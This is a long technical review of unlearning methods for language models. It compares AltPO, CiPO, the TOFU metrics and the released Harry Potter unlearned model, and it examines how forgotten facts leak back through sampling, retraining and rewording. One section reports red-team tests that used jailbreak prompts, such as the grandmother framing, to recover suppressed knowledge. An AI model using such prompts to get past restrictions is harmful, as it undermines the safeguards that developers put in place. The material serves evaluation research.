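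Other results on the 10% split show that the old answer doesn't always have to be pushed down separately. Gu and colleagues reached a Forget Quality of 0.63 by fine-tuning Llama-2 on invented answers alone, but Model Utility clearly fell, so harder training may explain part of the difference. GPT-4 wrote both their invented answers and the false variants used in TOFU's Truth Ratio. If the two sets resemble each other, the training would have raised the probability of the answers that the test compares with the truth.

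Wang and colleagues reached 0.52 on the same split by training the model to match a whole distribution, which includes a probability for the old answer. In the example, a target of 60% for "florist" and 2% for "civil engineer" would distinguish outcome B from outcome A, which the single label "florist" can't do. I think the better reading of the ablation is that training needs some information about how likely the old answer should be, and a negative term is one way to supply it.

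### Replacing the reasoning as well as the answer

Some newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can reveal a fact even if the answer doesn't. In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) tested one method that trained such a model to end with "I don't know". The model then gave the correct answer to just 5% of questions about the people it was meant to forget, but the leak score for its reasoning fell only from 0.79 to 0.64.

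CiPO replaces both parts. The model first writes a false answer, then a line of reasoning that leads to it without using the forgotten fact. Li and colleagues have the model write its own replacements because training on text far from what it already knows could damage the rest of its knowledge. In round *t*, the loss is

$$L_t = \mathbb{1}[t > T]\, L_{\text{pairs},t} + \alpha\, L_{\text{new}} + \omega\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

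*L*<sub>new</sub> is the likelihood loss on the counterfactual reasoning and answers, *L*<sub>retain</sub> protects other knowledge, and α and ω are weights. The symbol 𝟙[*t* > *T*] is zero during the first *T* rounds and one afterwards, so the preference loss *L*<sub>pairs,*t*</sub> starts only after a warm-up on likelihood training.

Before each round, the current model answers the forget questions again, and its new replies become the rejected text, while the preferred text stays the same. If the rejected text were also fixed, training would keep pushing down the original answer after the model had stopped giving it, even if the fact had reappeared in a different line of reasoning. The preference loss also divides each log-probability by the length of the text, and it uses no frozen copy of the model because that copy would still contain the forgotten fact.

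For their main test on real people, Li and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and had a language model judge the replies. Correct answers to the forget questions fell from 80% to 32%, and the reasoning leak score fell from 0.79 to 0.44, while accuracy on the retained questions rose from 79% to 81%. No other method they tested combined so much forgetting with so little loss, though the forgetting was incomplete.

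Their ablation, on a version of TOFU with added reasoning, agrees with the one for AltPO. After the warm-up, which trains only on the new text and the retain set, the model kept its general usefulness but had forgotten almost nothing. The warm-up is also shorter than the full procedure, so the comparison isn't perfectly equal. But removing the preference loss from the full procedure hurt forgetting more than removing any other part.

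### Pushing the old answer too far down

Pushing the true answer down can also leave it less likely than it would be in a model that had never seen it. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues found this in *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which compared eight methods on TOFU's 10% split with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Dorna and Mekala also led the work on AltPO, so this isn't an independent test, but the result is unfavourable to AltPO.

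The forgetting score in the table combines four measures of how much the model still reproduces or favours the old answers, and a higher score means less remaining knowledge. The privacy score is based on attacks that use a model's probabilities to tell whether a text was in its training data. It is high if those attacks give nearly the same results on the unlearned model as on the retain model.

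| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| "I don't know", likelihood | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Adjusted logits (Dong and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| "I don't know", preference | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 |

The two "I don't know" rows show the same contrast as the AltPO ablation, with a different kind of reply. Likelihood training on the refusal removed little, while adding a push against the old answer removed a great deal. But both preference methods went well past the target, which is to match the retain model's 0.31. An unnaturally low answer probability can identify a forgotten text just as an unnaturally high one can, which accounts for the poor privacy scores.

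Part of this overshoot probably comes from how Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings. They ran 27 trials per method and selected the best combination of forgetting and utility, without using the retain model, since a developer wouldn't normally have one. That rule favors settings that make the old answer as unlikely as possible. The settings in the original AltPO experiments were chosen by Forget Quality, which favors stopping near the retain model, and they scored 0.74. Gentler settings might therefore have done better here too.

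Dong and colleagues' method, which trains towards a fixed target, had a much better privacy score than AltPO but lost more utility. Its forgetting score of 0.27 was close to the retain model's, though slightly more of the old knowledge remained. The amount to subtract from the old token's logit is still a guess.

### Asking again, and retraining

Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely next token. In the example, this would give "florist" every time in both outcomes. Chat systems often sample instead, drawing each token at random according to its probability, and a user can ask the same question repeatedly. If the old answer has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With five attempts, this chance is 89% for outcome A and 10% for outcome B.

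*Leak@k* (2025) measures leakage by this growth over repeated attempts. It criticises earlier work for averaging the scores of individual samples, which hides what a user could obtain by asking repeatedly. It also describes how a small leak can grow within a single reply. In one example, the digit "1" is an unlikely first token of a sensitive answer, but once the model has sampled it, the next tokens, "3" and "years", become much more probable. Training may have made the model less likely to start the old answer but left it almost as likely to continue that answer once started. The subtitle of *Leak@k* states that unlearning "does not make LLMs forget" when replies are sampled in this way.

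A retain model can leak by this measure too. If it guesses "civil engineer" 2% of the time, it has a 64% chance of producing that answer at least once in 50 attempts. A user who doesn't know the truth would have trouble picking that guess out from the other professions, whereas in outcome A it would stand out as one of only two common answers. Repeated sampling is therefore most informative about unlearning if the tester samples the retain model the same number of times.

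Even if the old answer is improbable on every attempt, it may still be easy to bring back, and retraining tests for this. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a version of this test in which the attacker never sees the answers under test. They divided unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, into five groups of 157 and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Knowing the date of one event doesn't help anyone work out the date of another, so a recovered date must have come from information still in the weights.

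Deeb and Roger tested a simple form of substitution that turns every wrong option of a multiple-choice question into a statement and trains the model on those statements with the likelihood loss. Even before the retraining attack, it lowered accuracy less than the other methods did. For every method they tested on facts from pretraining, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. That figure covers settings that lowered accuracy on other material by at most 5%, and they report results for harsher settings separately. One of these methods directly lowers the probability of the true text, so pushing the old answer down doesn't by itself remove it. They didn't test a preference loss.

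They also found signs that facts learned in an extra round of fine-tuning are harder to recover than facts from pretraining, so TOFU may make methods look more robust than they are. Even on TOFU, Dorna and colleagues later pooled about 400 models from eight methods, including AltPO, and found many that had passed a test but then relearned the forget set faster than a retain model learned it. The Truth Ratio distinguished very well between models that had ever learned the facts and models that had not, but it scored only 0.43 out of 1 for robustness to this kind of retraining. The Forget Quality of 0.74 in the AltPO ablation is therefore weak evidence about what the model's weights still contain, though it is good evidence about the model's current probabilities.

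### Is the old answer hidden or gone?

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, argue that training on wrong answers hides knowledge without removing it. They picture a model's knowledge as a network in which, for example, a link labelled "born in" connects Wilhelm Wattenbach to Rantzau. Substitution adds links to Berlin or Geneva but leaves the original one in place. If a question rules out the added places, the model may answer "Rantzau" again.

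They express the difference through entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero if one answer has all the probability, and highest if every answer is equally likely. Sun and colleagues say that after real unlearning, the entropy should be about the same as in a model trained without the fact. They expect it to stay lower after substitution, because the probability has moved only to a limited number of wrong answers.

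That expectation isn't always right. On TOFU, AltPO with five alternatives left the model less confident in its replies to the forget questions than the retain model was. Self-confidence is only a rough guide to entropy, but a model that never learned the answer can clearly be confident and wrong, so low entropy doesn't prove that the old link has survived.

Sun and colleagues tested their argument by using Liu and colleagues' revised version of the Harry Potter method to try to remove knowledge of ten people from Llama-3.1-8B. The table below shows their results on questions about those people. The last column shows their own method, which has the model write multiple-choice questions about a person and then trains it to give every option the same probability.

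| | Original model | Substitution | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes to a true statement | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Says yes to a false statement used in training | 30% | 100% | 58% |
| Says yes to another false statement | 48% | 100% | 66% |
| Picks the right option out of five | 74% | 37% | 19% |
| Declines an open question | 0% | 9% | 93% |

The substituted model answers yes for every town, so its yes-or-no results don't show that it remembers Rantzau. This is a serious defect, and it grew worse as the model became better at suppressing answers to open questions. The correlation between the two was 0.84 across different learning rates and amounts of training data.

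The multiple-choice result is better evidence for hidden knowledge, because 37% is well above the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied widely, though, from 18% for one pair of people to 72% for another. The original model had scored only 49% on the pair at 72%, and surviving knowledge can't explain a rise after unlearning. There is also no retain model to show how many answers can be guessed from the names alone. For example, a model that had never read about Benedetto Varchi could still guess that he was born in Italy.

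The implementation may also matter. Sun and colleagues had a model write passages about other people and then inserted the target's name, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on text about the target. Liu and colleagues' version with 20 names admitted ignorance in most of its replies, compared with 9% in Sun and colleagues' test. The experiments also used different models and questions, so the cause is uncertain, but Sun and colleagues' test may be more informative about training on false biographies than about the published method.

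Their own method doesn't fully pass their test either. It brought multiple-choice accuracy down to chance, but they had trained the model on questions in that format. On the yes-or-no questions, the model still agreed with true statements more often than with false ones, although there were only 23 true statements. They also adjusted the learning rate until the model declined to write about the person, so this tuning partly explains the 93% refusal rate.

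Sun and colleagues concede that there is "no clear boundary" between hiding and removing. They suggest that, with unlimited alternatives, it would be easier for the model to drop the old link than to memorise all the new ones. They consider this impractical for open questions, which have too many possible answers, so they train on only a few options. Their experiments don't include AltPO, which pushes the old answer down directly. It would be worth testing an AltPO model and a retain model on the same multiple-choice questions.

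## How convincing are the replacement answers?

A replacement answer can be convincing in four ways. It can be fluent, meaning grammatical and free of gibberish, and it can fit the question. It can be stable, meaning the model gives the same answer when a user rewords the question. It can also resemble what a retain model would say. Only this resemblance is part of the definition of unlearning, but someone reading a single reply can judge only its fluency and fit.

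A model can meet one of these standards and fail the next. Suppose a user asks what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does for a living. "Her favourite season is autumn" is fluent but doesn't answer the question. "Her father is a florist" answers it, but the same model might say "dentist" if the user asks how he earns his money, because training may have covered only one wording. Another model might say "florist" however the user asks, and still differ greatly from a retain model that gives "florist" a probability of 1%.

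Stability and resemblance can even conflict, since a model that is guessing may guess differently each time. If a model draws each answer at random from the same probabilities *p*<sub>i</sub>, two of its answers agree with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

If a model puts 90% of its probability on one profession and spreads the rest thinly, two independently sampled answers will match about 81% of the time. If it gives five professions equal probability, they will match 20% of the time. A model trained on one consistent false biography could therefore give very stable answers and, because of that stability, differ from a retain model.

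### The Harry Potter completions

The completions that Eldan and Russinovich published show how these standards come apart.

| Prompt asks for | Completion | Fluent | Fits | Stable | Like a retain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who Harry Potter is | "a British actor, writer, and director" | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Depends on the forget set |
| His two best friends | "a talking cat and a dragon" | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Doubtful |
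| More Harry Potter characters, after Snape | Snape is from *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* | Yes | No | Unknown | Doubtful |
| Famous fictional schools | Hogwarts, from the "Harry Hex" series | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No |

Whether a retain model would call Harry Potter an actor depends on what the developer wants to remove. A model trained on everything except the novels would still learn from reviews and film pages that he is a fictional wizard, so it would not call him an actor. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that their method may remove more than its target, including the Wikipedia article on the books, and suggest teaching the model such material again. If the developer wants to remove every text about Harry Potter, the retain model would have only an ordinary English name to go on, and "a British actor" would be a reasonable guess.

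When the prompt has Harry go back to class and see his best friends, the talking cat and the dragon disappear, and the friends are called Sarah and Emily. The two prompts aren't quite equivalent, though, because the classroom suggests human friends, and a retain model might well respond to the same hint. The dragon is more suspicious, since it could mean that the model still associates Harry's name with fantasy. But the completion continues "One day, they decide", so the model may just be writing a children's story. A simple test would be to put ordinary names into the prompt that produced the dragon and count how often the original Llama-2 supplies one. If it does so much less often than the unlearned model does for Harry, some of the old association has probably survived.

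The Snape completion contradicts its prompt, which describes Snape as a character from Harry Potter. The Hogwarts completion doesn't resemble the output of either possible retain model. A model trained on other text about the books would name J. K. Rowling as their author, and a model trained on no text about them would be unlikely to produce the word "Hogwarts". The completion also attributes a nonexistent series, "Harry Hex", to the real novelist Sarah Pinborough.

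### Scoring sense and gibberish

TOFU's Forget Quality can't detect such problems because it compares the probabilities of prepared sentences and doesn't examine what the model writes. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* therefore adds two measures of the model's replies.

Forget Utility is the share of replies to forget-set questions that GPT-4o mini rates as coherent and consistent with the question. It scores each reply 0 or 1. Under its instructions, a coherent refusal gets 1, and a reply that changes the subject's name gets 0, even if the change is only from "Mohit Khasran" to "Mohit Khasranav". The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so a model that has forgotten nothing can get full marks. Because each reply is scored separately, the metric also misses contradictions between replies, such as a woman's father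 being a florist in one and an actor in the next.

Cleanness Indistinguishability compares the unlearned model with the retain model. A small classifier, trained to recognise gibberish, estimates the probability *c* that a reply is clean text. The measure is then

$$\text{CI} = \text{KS}\big(c(\text{unlearned model's replies}),\; c(\text{retain model's replies})\big)$$

where KS is the p-value of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. As with Forget Quality, a high value means that the test found no clear difference. Mekala and colleagues also considered measuring how predictable another language model finds the text. They rejected this because nonsense made of repeated words is highly predictable.

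The table shows their results on TOFU's 10% split with Llama-2-7B, averaged over three random seeds for each unlearning method.

| Model | Forget Quality | Forget Utility | Mean cleanness | Cleanness Indistinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.00 | 0.93 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Reversed training | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
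| "I don't know", preference loss | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.68 | About 0 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Retain model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Negative Preference Optimization does almost as well as AltPO on the usual test of forgetting, but the judge rejected four in five of its replies. When asked for the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, a model trained with it produced fragments such as "li/g the link' link's". An AltPO-trained model, when asked about both parents, answered that the father was a well-known actor and the mother a military officer.

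The refusal method scored only 0.65, even though the judge accepts refusals, because the model often failed to produce one. When asked about another author's father, it replied "hh alloof. hopefully." On the 1% split, where it had to forget only two authors, the same method scored a perfect 1.00 for Forget Utility, but its Cleanness Indistinguishability was still only 7 × 10⁻⁶. Gibberish can't be the reason, because its replies were on average as clean as the retain model's. Probably the stock refusals all received nearly the same cleanness score, while the retain model's varied answers received varied scores. That would make the refusals easy to recognise as a set, even though each one was sensible.

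Convincing replies are also poor evidence of forgetting. A model trained only to raise the likelihood of the alternative answers failed the Forget Quality test by a wide margin, yet it had a mean cleanness of 0.94 and a Cleanness Indistinguishability of 0.12, which passes the 0.05 threshold.

### How far to trust the two scores

The ablation table for AltPO gives Negative Preference Optimization a Forget Utility of 0.52, but the score reported elsewhere is 0.20. Forget Quality and Model Utility are identical in both places, so the rows seem to describe the same models. The 0.20 score varied by less than 0.01 across the three seeds, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the difference. The judge's scores for other methods also differ between two versions of the ablation results. For likelihood training on the alternatives alone, the score is 0.87 in one version and 0.97 in the other.

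Mekala and colleagues don't explain these differences. They may have run the judge more than once, with different instructions or on different replies, but nothing in the paper confirms this. The 0.20 figure is safer to use because it appears in both main comparisons, once with its variation across seeds. The method does far worse than AltPO on either figure, but differences of 0.1 between other methods deserve little weight.

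Cleanness Indistinguishability has a different weakness, which is that differences that hardly matter can lower the score. The model before unlearning writes sensible replies, and its mean cleanness is only 0.03 below the retain model's, yet it fails the test. With 400 questions, its score corresponds to a gap of about 0.15 between the two cumulative curves. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model writes nonsense.

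AltPO didn't pass everywhere either. On Llama-3.2-3B, its Forget Utility was again 0.86, but its Cleanness Indistinguishability fell to 3 × 10⁻⁵, with a mean cleanness of 0.89 against 0.95 for the retain model. AltPO still led the other methods but no longer nearly matched the retain model, although Mekala and colleagues write that all the trends on Llama-2 hold for this model too.

### When is a false answer faithful?

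Mekala and colleagues expect a model to answer plausibly about people it has never encountered, even if it invents the answer, and they count failure to do so as lost utility. They also warn that repeating one invented answer with certainty spreads misinformation. These positions are compatible because an answer can imitate the retain model and still mislead a reader.

An invented answer is a faithful imitation if the retain model would give answers of that kind about as often and with about as much confidence. It is misinformation if a reader could reasonably take it for a fact about the world. An answer can be both. For example, if a retain model confidently but wrongly guesses that a real historian was born in Berlin, an unlearned model that does the same has imitated it well, and both mislead the reader. The unlearned model's developer can't justify the falsehood to the historian's family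 by pointing out that retraining would have produced it too.

Some replacement answers are misleading but not faithful. For example, a model fine-tuned on a single false birthplace for Stephen King, Beijing, gives that answer confidently. Training on several alternative answers lowers this confidence. Answers on TOFU are often faithful and harmless, because the writers it asks about are fictional and false claims about them mislead nobody.

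TOFU also makes invented answers look more natural than they may be elsewhere. Its retain model learned from thousands of questions about the remaining authors, each with a full and confident answer, so it would likely answer questions about unfamiliar authors in the same way. For a chat model that normally admits ignorance, the faithful answer would be "I don't know" rather than an invented biography.

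Requiring replacements to be false creates a further mismatch. Li and colleagues aim for what the model would say if it had never been exposed to the knowledge, but they prompt it to change the facts in the true answer. A model without that knowledge could still guess right. This matters most for yes-or-no questions, where the only false answer is the opposite of the true one. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that TOFU contains such questions and that a model can easily guess the answers. If a retain model says yes to half of them, a model trained always to deny the truth would be wrong suspiciously often.

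### Asking the question in other words

The usual tests use one wording of each question. *SAUL* (2026) adds a reworded version of every TOFU question to test whether unlearning is stable. Each rewording must use a new sentence structure, copy no more than three consecutive words from the original, and keep the meaning and correct answer unchanged. The reworded questions are not used in training, so the model can't learn replacement answers to them directly.

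*Unlearning That Lasts* applies the same idea to RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, by rewording each fill-in-the-blank sentence and direct question in several ways. For some questions, a rewording produced the correct answer when the original wording had not. Someone using the model normally could get the correct answer this way by accident.

The type of rewording also matters. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares pairs of English rewordings of the same question to see which gives the correct answer a higher likelihood. The models had gone through SimNPO, a suppression method related to Negative Preference Optimization. Rewordings that used a modal verb, such as "can" or "might", won 68% of their comparisons, while those that changed the word order won 42%. Modal versions ranked first in all three model families. They won even more often before unlearning (78%), so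 unlearning didn't create their advantage. Only 28 questions had a modal version. Still, a tester who only changed the word order would tend to miss the wordings that make the correct answer more likely.

These tests check whether the true answer returns, but not whether the false answers agree with one another. There is reason to expect disagreement, because replacement facts written independently can contradict one another, as Ye and colleagues found. Different wordings of a question could then produce different replacement answers. To measure this properly, a tester would ask the unlearned model and a retain model the same reworded questions and compare how consistently each answers.

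Inconsistent answers weaken privacy if the truth is among them. Suppose a user asks about Stephen King's birthplace in ten ways and gets seven different foreign cities once each, and Portland three times. The user can infer the right answer without already knowing it, because only Portland recurs. If the true answer never appears, varied guesses reveal much less, since a retain model's guesses might vary too. A false answer that never changes doesn't expose the old fact, but its consistency may reveal that the model was trained to give it.

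### Can outsiders tell that a model has forgotten something?

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from the originals. They made four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters forget dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. Their two unlearning methods were Negative Preference Optimization and RMU, which moves the model's internal representations of the forget set towards a fixed random vector.

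For each model, they collected replies to 2,900 questions about the forgotten subjects and 2,900 general exam questions, from both the original and the unlearned version. They trained one classifier on the text of the replies and another on the activations just before the final logits, which anyone who can run the model's weights can read. The table gives accuracy on new prompts, where guessing would score 50%.

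| Unlearned model | Evidence | Forgotten subjects | General exam questions | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | Text | 91% | 54% | 50% |
| Yi-34B, RMU | Text | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | Activations | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B, Negative Preference Optimization | Text | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Some of this detection was easy because unlearning had visibly damaged the models. Yi-34B's accuracy on general exam questions fell from 72% to 42% after Negative Preference Optimization, and models trained with either method produced gibberish about the forgotten subjects. But after RMU, Yi-34B answered the general questions fluently, and its answers were indistinguishable from the original model's on a standard measure of fluency. The text classifier still identified 96% of them correctly. So fluent text can contain traces of unlearning that a human reader or a gibberish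 detector would miss.

An outsider may not need the original version of the same model. A classifier trained on Zephyr-7B's activations correctly labelled 99% of cases from Yi-34B and 75% from Llama-3.1-8B. But a classifier trained on the Llama model did little better than guessing on the other three models.

Chen and colleagues argue that detection helps attackers choose their targets, since someone looking for dangerous knowledge among many downloadable models could concentrate on those that had unlearned something and try to restore it. They also tested whether a detector could tell which prompts concern the forgotten material. It used four statistics, including how evenly the model spreads its next-token probabilities and how far these have moved from the original model's. Accuracy exceeded 70% on an even mix of relevant and irrelevant prompts. This second kind of detection would be more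 serious for a person whose data was erased, because it could identify them as the subject of the erasure request.

Neither tested method uses substitution. Replacement answers should at least remove the most obvious sign of unlearning, which is gibberish. AltPO's Cleanness Indistinguishability score of 0.92 on Llama-2 supports this. But replacement answers can still distort the model's probabilities. AltPO scored very badly in the later privacy comparison by Dorna and colleagues because it had made the true answers unnaturally unlikely. Training on a single invented answer could also concentrate the model's probability, while training on many could spread it out. The detector's statistics respond to both changes.

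Chen and colleagues' classifiers learned to distinguish an unlearned model from its original, but a retain model would presumably differ from the original too, at least on the forgotten subjects. For privacy, the more relevant comparison is between the unlearned model and the retain model. If no outsider could tell those two apart, the unlearned model's replies would reveal no more about the erasure than the retain model's would.

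AltPO's replies don't fully meet that standard. The judge rejected about 14% of them on the 10% split, compared with almost none of the retain model's. Mekala and colleagues attribute the rejections to slightly altered names. If the failures were independent, someone who asked all 20 TOFU questions about one forgotten author would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad reply. The real figure is probably lower, because some names may be much harder for the model to reproduce than others.

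Even a perfect match with the retain model would protect some people better than others. The removal of a private individual could go unnoticed, since nobody expects a model to give their birthplace. But if a model could describe the careers of hundreds of novelists and not Stephen King's, people would suspect that he had been removed, however natural its answers were.

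## What could testers still get out of the Harry Potter model?

Eldan and Russinovich didn't think their tests could settle whether the model had forgotten the books. They compared the problem to jailbreaking, in which people try to talk a model out of its restrictions, and published the model's weights so that others could look for remaining knowledge. Testers call this model the WHP model, after the paper's title. Several groups examined the released weights, while others wrote their own versions of the method and tested those. Some of these versions leave out most of the original method, so their scores are weak evidence about the WHP model.

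Eldan and Russinovich had already found a few leaks. The model listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, and it supplied the word "Mudblood" when a prompt described the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents. They write that every leak they found was at the level of a Wikipedia article. They suspect that their forget set was too narrow, since it covered the books but not, for example, the merchandise or the theme park. That doesn't explain "Mudblood", which comes from the novels.

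### Ten questions at home

In early 2024, Adam Shostack of the University of Washington downloaded the WHP model to his home computer and asked it ten questions for *The Boy Who Survived*. Two replies named Harry Potter outright and two came close. When he asked what a muggle is, the model referred him to a "harry harris series" by the novelist Jasper Fforde. When he asked again in almost identical words, it correctly explained that muggles are the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books, but attributed the books to Terry Pratchett. The prompt "He who shall not be named" produced a video-game character called Voldemar Grunther, and a slightly different wording produced the villain of "the Harry Potter series by Michael Scott".

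Ten hand-picked questions can't give a leak rate, and Shostack didn't put them to the original Llama-2. But a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that Eldan and Russinovich's abstract was too broad in claiming to "effectively erase" the model's ability to recall Harry Potter content. A model that knew nothing of the books couldn't have guessed what a muggle is. The two muggle replies also show the effect of sampling, since a tester who asked only once might have seen only the near miss.

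The wrong author names suggest that training had weakened the link between the series and J. K. Rowling without removing it. In a later question, Shostack described a news article about a British man whose life was ridiculous because his name was Harry Potter. The model explained the joke and named both Rowling and "The Boy Who Lived".

The word "mudblood" gave a different result. When Shostack asked what it meant, the model invented two meanings, first a creature with powers of light and dark magic, then a low-level player in a video game. The model had produced the word when Eldan and Russinovich gave it a description, but it couldn't produce the description when Shostack gave it the word. These are only a few attempts, but they show why a tester should test both directions.

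In an earlier audit, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) also found that the WHP model could still output content related to the books. They used a method they proposed in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* to tell whether a model has trained on a given text. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, so the method averages the log-probabilities of the least likely 20% of tokens and treats a high average as a sign of training. The WHP model correctly answered some of 103 selected trivia questions, but because the questions were selected, the result doesn't show how often it would answer trivia questions correctly in general.

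### Changing the prompt

Lynch, Guo and colleagues examined the WHP model most thoroughly, running eight tests on it in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (February 2024). Several of the tests use Familiarity, the score that GPT-4 gives a model's completions for Harry Potter content. On ordinary English prompts, the WHP model scored about 0.09, 77% below the original Llama-2. They then changed the conditions to see whether the score would rise and whether the gap to Llama-2 would shrink.

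They had GPT-4 translate the prompts into Spanish and Russian, because fine-tuning in one language doesn't always carry over to others. Both models' scores dropped a lot, and the WHP model still scored lower than Llama-2. If training had affected only English, the two models should have scored about the same in translation, so some of the forgetting carried over. But Llama-2 itself scored so poorly in these languages that the test can't measure how much.

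Next, the testers tried two jailbreaking prompts. In one, they told the model that it knew everything about Harry Potter, and in the other, they asked for help remembering books that a grandmother used to read aloud. The prompts raised the WHP model's score modestly and narrowed the gap to Llama-2.

Adding context also raised the score and narrowed the gap. The context was the first few lines of the first book, a one-paragraph summary of the series, or a three-paragraph summary. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers to the test prompts out of the summaries, but the longer one still mentions Hogwarts, Dumbledore, Voldemort and Muggles. A model with no knowledge of the books could copy those names into its completions. The grader is supposed to ignore names that appear in the prompt, but it isn't clear whether the text it received included the summary, so part of the rise may come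 from copying rather than recall.

In one comparison, the WHP model's training worked better than a simple instruction, at least for a model of this size. Lynch and colleagues told both Llama-2 and the WHP model to behave as if they knew nothing about Harry Potter. The instruction lowered Llama-2's score, but not to the WHP model's level, and it barely affected the WHP model. An instruction may work better on a more capable model. When Shostack asked GPT-4 to act as a model trained to forget Harry Potter, it declined to describe "He Who Shall Not Be Named" but mentioned the series, which showed that it recognised the name. With a stricter instruction, it revealed nothing.

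### Why did the Familiarity scores differ?

Eldan and Russinovich had reported a much larger fall for the same model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) give a third measurement in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They appear to have retrained the model themselves, because their scores for the original method differ between two training set-ups, and a fixed set of weights would score the same in both. The table uses the scores from the first set-up. The value of 0.39 follows from the two figures that Lynch and colleagues give.

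| Measured by | Unlearned model | Original Llama-2 | After unlearning | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Russinovich | Released | 0.290 | 0.007 | 98% |
| Lynch and colleagues | Released | About 0.39 | About 0.09 | 77% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Retrained | 0.533 | 0.044 | 92% |

The middle column shows that the original Llama-2's score ranged from 0.29 to 0.53, although nobody had changed the model between measurements. So the measurement itself varies a lot, regardless of unlearning. Results in Spanish also conflict. Lynch and colleagues found that Llama-2's score dropped a great deal, while Sheshadri and colleagues found that it rose from 0.533 to 0.683, even though the two teams share several members and describe the same grader settings.

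A difference in scale can't explain the gap between 98% and 77%, because multiplying all the scores by a constant wouldn't change the percentage. Both groups also weighted the completions in the same way. Which checkpoint Eldan and Russinovich released doesn't matter either, as long as it came from step 80 or later, because their score was 0.007 from then on.

The grader is a more likely cause. Lynch and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4 and slightly different instructions. They asked for "just the score, in one token" and then, in the next line, for reasoning followed by the score. Eldan and Russinovich don't say whether their reading of the completions changed the published numbers.

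Later evidence suggests that the original grading instructions produce many false alarms. To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, tried them with GPT-4o mini on 50 questions about Harry Potter. Only 28% of the flagged replies actually revealed knowledge of the books. GPT-4o mini is smaller than the models either group used, so this rate may not apply to their graders.

False alarms raise a low score more than a high one. If the grader in the retest wrongly gave full marks to 8.4% of the completions that revealed nothing, a true score of 0.007 would become 0.09, and a true score of 0.290 would become 0.35, close to the 0.39 in the retest. Grading errors could therefore account for most of the disagreement, but the original grader might equally have missed leaks that the newer one caught.

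The prompts seem a less likely cause. Lynch and colleagues thank Eldan for providing evaluation prompts, so the two sets probably overlap and may be identical. Completion length could also affect the scores, but the retest used only 20 tokens per completion, which should have kept its scores low because a short text has less room for a telltale name. If both groups used 300 prompts, the scores correspond to about two completions with full marks in one test and 27 in the other. A person could read all of these in a few minutes and decide which grader was right.

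### Trivia questions

Lynch and colleagues' main objection to Familiarity would apply even if the grader were perfect. A model can score highly only by writing terms from the books, and the method trains it to write other words instead. The test therefore closely resembles the training, and a model could score low while still retaining information about the plot.

One of their examples shows how little a completion may reveal. In the prompt, Ron and Hermione are practising spells when Ron accidentally casts one with an unexpected effect. The spell shrinks Hermione in Llama-2's completion and opens a portal in the living room in the WHP model's. Neither completion contains a recognisable fact from the books, although Llama-2 can certainly identify the characters.

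Lynch and colleagues therefore tested knowledge with 1,239 trivia questions, which they made by giving GPT-4 some samples and asking for more. In one format, the model wrote a short answer and GPT-4 compared it with the correct one. In the other, the model chose between two options by answering A or B. The two-option questions had an easy and a hard version, and the false answers in the hard one were more plausible and more closely related to the books.

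Despite the large gap in Familiarity, the two models answered questions about the books almost equally well. The WHP model scored close to Llama-2 on two-option questions and slightly higher on short-answer questions. This is the paper's central result because it implies that Familiarity can fall by 77% with little or no loss in the ability to answer these questions.

The two formats don't provide equally good evidence. Suppose that a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest. With two options, its expected accuracy is

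$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}$$

A fall in knowledge from 60% to 40% would then lower accuracy only from 80% to 70%, so this format halves any difference between the models. Short-answer questions don't have this problem, since the name of Harry's owl is hard to guess.

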